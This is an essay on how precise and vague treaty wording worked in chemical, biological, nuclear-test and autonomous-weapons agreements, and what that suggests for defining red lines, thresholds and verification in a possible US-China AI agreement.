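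Linos and Pegram checked 22 of these provisions against institutions in 107 countries. When the principles used firm language, such as "shall", the probability that a country would adopt a provision rose from 55 to 74 percent, according to their summary for Good Authority, a political science website. The probability stayed the same or fell for flexible provisions, which used words such as "may". Authoritarian governments ignored the flexible provisions or made less effort on them than before. Chile, a democracy, gave its institution no power to hear individual complaints, and the responsible minister defended this by pointing out that the principles didn't require it.

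The result calls for caution, because "shall" and "may" differ more in how firm they are than in how clear they are, and a human rights office is very different from a weapon. But if the result holds for AI, a promise that governments "may" share information about loss of control could be no more effective than saying nothing, and might even give a reluctant government an excuse not to share it.

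Inspectors also know what to look for when a limit is precise, but a government may still refuse to let them in. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because it requires monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the country being inspected. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage, so governments may be less willing to admit better-equipped inspectors.

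*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests that AI could worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy through a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side less sure that the government is complying. Domestic critics of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Vague wording avoids the circle, but only because nobody tries to verify compliance.

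### Just below the line

People can treat an exact limit as a target. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed that no cruiser should exceed 10,000 tons. Most existing cruisers were much smaller, but the navies promptly began building ships of almost exactly 10,000 tons.

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips above certain performance levels, including how fast they exchange data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was much like its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 complied with the rule, and customers could still use it to train powerful models.

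A limit on computing power is easy to undercut even without a special product. Suppose two governments require a warning before any training run above 10^26 operations, and a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25. If new methods get three times as much out of each operation, the model will be about as capable as one that once would have needed 2.7 × 10^26. Daley adds that a company could split a run among several firms or countries, or improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which requires no new training run. Companies can also undercut a limit on test scores by training a model to score just below it.

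A vague rule can make people more cautious than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 wouldn't slow them down, but a sign telling them to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

Companies can interpret a vague rule differently. Suppose five companies must avoid giving "significant" help with a dangerous task. They release models that raise novices' success by 20, 25, 30, 35 and 70 points, an average of 36, and each sincerely believes it has complied. If the rule instead set a limit of 40 points and all five companies released models at 39, the average would rise, but the most dangerous model would give 39 points of help instead of 70. With catastrophic misuse, the most dangerous model matters most, because an attacker can choose which one to use.

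Vague rules also encourage companies to work up to a limit, but outsiders can't see them doing it. A company's lawyers will estimate how much help a regulator is likely to tolerate, and its engineers can aim just below that. With the A800, by contrast, American officials could read the specifications and see how the chip stayed within the rule. They tightened the rule a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought a great many chips, so seeing the problem is only useful if somebody can change the rule quickly.

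Negotiators can reduce the damage by setting the limit well below the level they fear, so that a company working right up to the limit is still some way from a catastrophe. Europe's Code of Practice tries to do this with its safety margins.

### A purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses both general and precise wording, for different tasks. It counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, and the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the purpose. A laboratory may therefore keep a tiny sample of nerve agent to test gas masks, but keeping several tonnes would breach the treaty because the tests wouldn't require that much.

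The treaty also has schedules, which list the chemicals that governments have to declare and inspectors have to check. The ban is not limited to the chemicals on these lists.

The difference mattered in March 2018, when someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. A woman who later came across the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks weren't on the schedules, but Costanzi and Koblentz show that the weapon was still illegal, despite later claims of a loophole, because the purpose test already banned any use of a toxic chemical to harm people. The omission meant that governments didn't have to declare Novichoks or admit inspectors to the places that made them.

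Updating the list took much longer than applying the general ban. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia, the accused country, objected and made its own proposal, which included chemicals the United States had once studied as weapons. After Russia dropped its most disputed item, the members accepted both proposals in November 2019. The first change to the list in the treaty's history took effect in June 2020.

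Two months later, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that still wasn't on the schedules, so again only the general ban covered the attack. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the amendment an important example of cooperation but asks whether it solved the treaty's compliance problems or only hid them temporarily.

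The precise rules had loopholes that a government could use. Costanzi and Koblentz note that countries don't have to declare a facility for the newly listed chemicals if they have already dismantled it. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre where Soviet scientists had reportedly developed the Novichoks.

Vague parts of the treaty caused disputes too. It lists "law enforcement" as a permitted purpose but doesn't fully define the term. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. The treaty's members took until 2021 to decide that spraying such chemicals, which act on the central nervous system, isn't legitimate law enforcement.

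An AI agreement could copy this structure by combining a general ban on providing AI that helps people carry out mass-casualty attacks with a list of tests that trigger outside inspection. The ban would still cover new dangers missing from the list. The purpose test would be harder to copy. A government that stockpiles nerve agent usually wants a weapon, but a company that releases a general-purpose model nearly always has an innocent purpose, and the harm comes from somebody else's use of it. The general ban would therefore have to depend on what a model can do or what its developer could reasonably foresee.

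### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also has a purpose test. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list specific agents, and its general wording still covers organisms that scientists make with methods unknown in the 1970s.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. More exact wording would hardly have stopped it, since nobody doubted that the programme was illegal. The problem was that the treaty gave other countries no way to check for violations. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the treaty's members in December 2026 that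 it still provides no way to verify compliance.

Negotiators tried and failed to add inspections. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The word "protective" adds to the difficulty, because a defence laboratory may need a little of a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine, and the treaty doesn't specify how much is allowed.

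Like a fermenter, a data centre can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. The same one can train a medical model and a hacking tool, and an inspector might learn a company's most valuable secrets. But computing clusters are easier to find than a small biology laboratory because they are large and use a lot of electricity.

### When zero is not precise enough

In early 1963 American and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than anything from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed inspections.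 It was clear about which tests it banned, and both countries moved their testing underground.

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set an exact limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, but the two countries lacked a common way to measure a test's size. The United States repeatedly suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because experts disagreed about how to calculate the size of an explosion from the tremor it caused. In 1988, each country measured a test at the other's site. The results helped settle the argument and led to better rules for checking compliance.

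The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion but doesn't define "explosion". The nuclear powers had wanted to keep small tests of different sizes, and they avoided choosing between these by agreeing on a limit of zero. American officials read zero as ruling out any experiment in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, however briefly. In 2019 and 2020 they accused Russia of breaking that standard, and Russia denied it. The monitoring network can't settle the matter because the disputed experiments would be far smaller than the explosions of about a kiloton it was designed to detect. On-site inspections aren't available because the treaty has never come into force.

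So even an exact number left room for dispute about what the parties were counting. "No loss of control" sounds absolute, but it would have the same weakness in an AI agreement, because the two governments could count different events as a loss of control.

Another part of the test ban's history is more encouraging. Before political talks on the 1996 treaty began, a group of scientists from many countries had spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect tests. Much of that work went into the treaty's monitoring system.

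### Thirteen years without a definition

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva without an agreed definition. The Pentagon defines them as weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. China's 2018 position paper uses a much narrower definition, under which the weapon must be lethal, operate without any human control, be impossible to stop once started, and be able to learn and expand its own functions. A drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can recall would be autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China could support banning such weapons while giving up almost nothing.

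Many countries and campaigners preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" when discussing autonomous weapons. Most people could support it because it left open how much control was enough. The phrase kept discussions going while armies continued to develop the weapons.

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and the talks work by consensus, so one unwilling government can hold up the rest. This resistance seems to explain the delay better than the missing definition does, since governments that wanted a ban could probably have found a definition sooner.

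### Talk first or define first?

Several American experts want the American and Chinese governments to compare how they test AI before they negotiate any limits. Before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that talks should build a common understanding of AI's dangers and possible countermeasures. They pointed out that American and Soviet experts had worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War. Writing for the Brookings Institution in July, they endorsed what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its safeguards conditional on the other's. The two countries then don't have to define a violation, since neither has made a promise it could break.

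Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, gives a more technical reason for starting with tests in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He notes that AI tests are still immature and mostly lack common standards, so a red line that relied on them would be hard to apply even if both governments wanted it. He wants the two sides to compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem, without sharing either the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or specialised knowledge from fields such as biology. Singer thinks the 2024 talks in Geneva failed because the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. He is more hopeful now, partly because an Anthropic co-founder said Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results were similar to his own company's.

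Chinese scholars reasonably worry that, under this approach, whoever supplies the tests may end up setting the definition. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but only if the exchange is mutual. She says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also doesn't want "AI security" to become a reason for restricting open models or scientific exchange.

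Researchers at the same university were suspicious when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the May summit that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI and then spread them around the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to win a contest over global norms.

Some Chinese scholars do want clearer definitions. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks alongside technical exchanges. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants both governments to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, because he thinks a complete ban is unrealistic. Both would start on definitions earlier than MacCarthy and Schonander would. The Chinese scholars speak for themselves, not for their government.

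Supporters of immediate red lines, such as those who signed the 2025 global call, think the slower approach assumes there is time. Trust between Washington and Beijing may take many years to build, and a model could pass any sensible limit long before then. A company or government that already has a dangerous ability will also be less willing to ban it. But the constraints proposed by the former Biden official Chris McGuire fall mostly on China, and Beijing would probably see them as the kind of one-sided framework that Cai rejects.

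The supporters are right about the time. But a red line that nobody can measure gives little protection, as the dispute over zero-yield tests shows, so the work on testing is needed either way. The disagreement is over whether to set a date for turning that work into limits. Daley suggests a compromise on pace, with joint technical work in short cycles that could begin unofficially, since work on AI can't take the two decades that the nuclear scientists took.

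He also discusses a weaker bargain than a ban. Each country would have to declare training runs above a precise size threshold in advance and let the other monitor them, but it could still carry them out. Governments may find a precise threshold easier to accept if crossing it means they have to inform a rival rather than stop. Even this bargain would fail if one side believed that a short lead in AI could become permanent, because it would then have a strong reason to hide its training runs.

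### What can stay vague, and until when

The six parts of a definition can become precise at different times. How soon each part needs to be precise depends on what the two governments want to use the definition for.

| Part | To exchange test methods | To warn each other | To ban or limit a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | A rough list | General words, plus a few named events | General words, plus a list that the parties can update |
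| Severity floor | Not needed | Not needed | Can stay rough if the limit concerns abilities |
| AI's contribution | Can stay vague | A reasonable suspicion is enough | An exact amount |
| Baseline | Each side states its own | Not needed | The same for both, with a fixed date |
| Test | The subject of the talks | A few short questions | The same for both, with the tasks kept secret |
| Judge | Not needed | The sender, though the other side may ask questions | Named in advance |

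The wording on the kind of harm can stay general permanently, as it has in the chemical and biological treaties. AI's contribution, the baseline and the test have to be defined exactly at the same time, because a limit of 10 points on that contribution means nothing without a baseline and a test. The parties can leave choosing a judge until last, but a ban needs one, because otherwise each party will judge itself.

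Vague treaty terms can become precise later, but not automatically. Abbott and colleagues describe how the 1985 ozone convention, written mostly in general language, led within two years to the Montreal Protocol, which set exact rules for individual chemicals. By contrast, the promise to negotiate nuclear disarmament is no more exact than when states made it in 1968. An AI agreement could at least set a deadline for the parties to replace "significant" with a number, and specify what happens if they miss it.

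Two countries may also find it easier to agree on precise wording than a hundred would. Kassab's *Agree to Disagree?* uses a mathematical model of environmental agreements to show that precision tends to attract more members when countries have similar institutional capacity, while groups whose capacities vary widely need more ambiguity. The United States and China, unlike most countries, both have laboratories that can test advanced models. But in the same model, governments need more vagueness the more they worry about failing to comply, and that worry is strong in both Washington and Beijing.

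The evidence for any such timetable is thin. The best study of how wording affects governments concerns human rights offices, and the experiment with lawyers used an imaginary treaty. The chemical and biological bans have similar purpose tests and very different inspection systems, but chemical plants are also easier to inspect than biology laboratories, so we can't tell from them how much the wording mattered. None of these treaties covered a technology that changes as fast as AI. The ozone negotiators needed two years to get from general language to exact rules, while the A800 chip was on sale within weeks of the export rule it was designed to satisfy.
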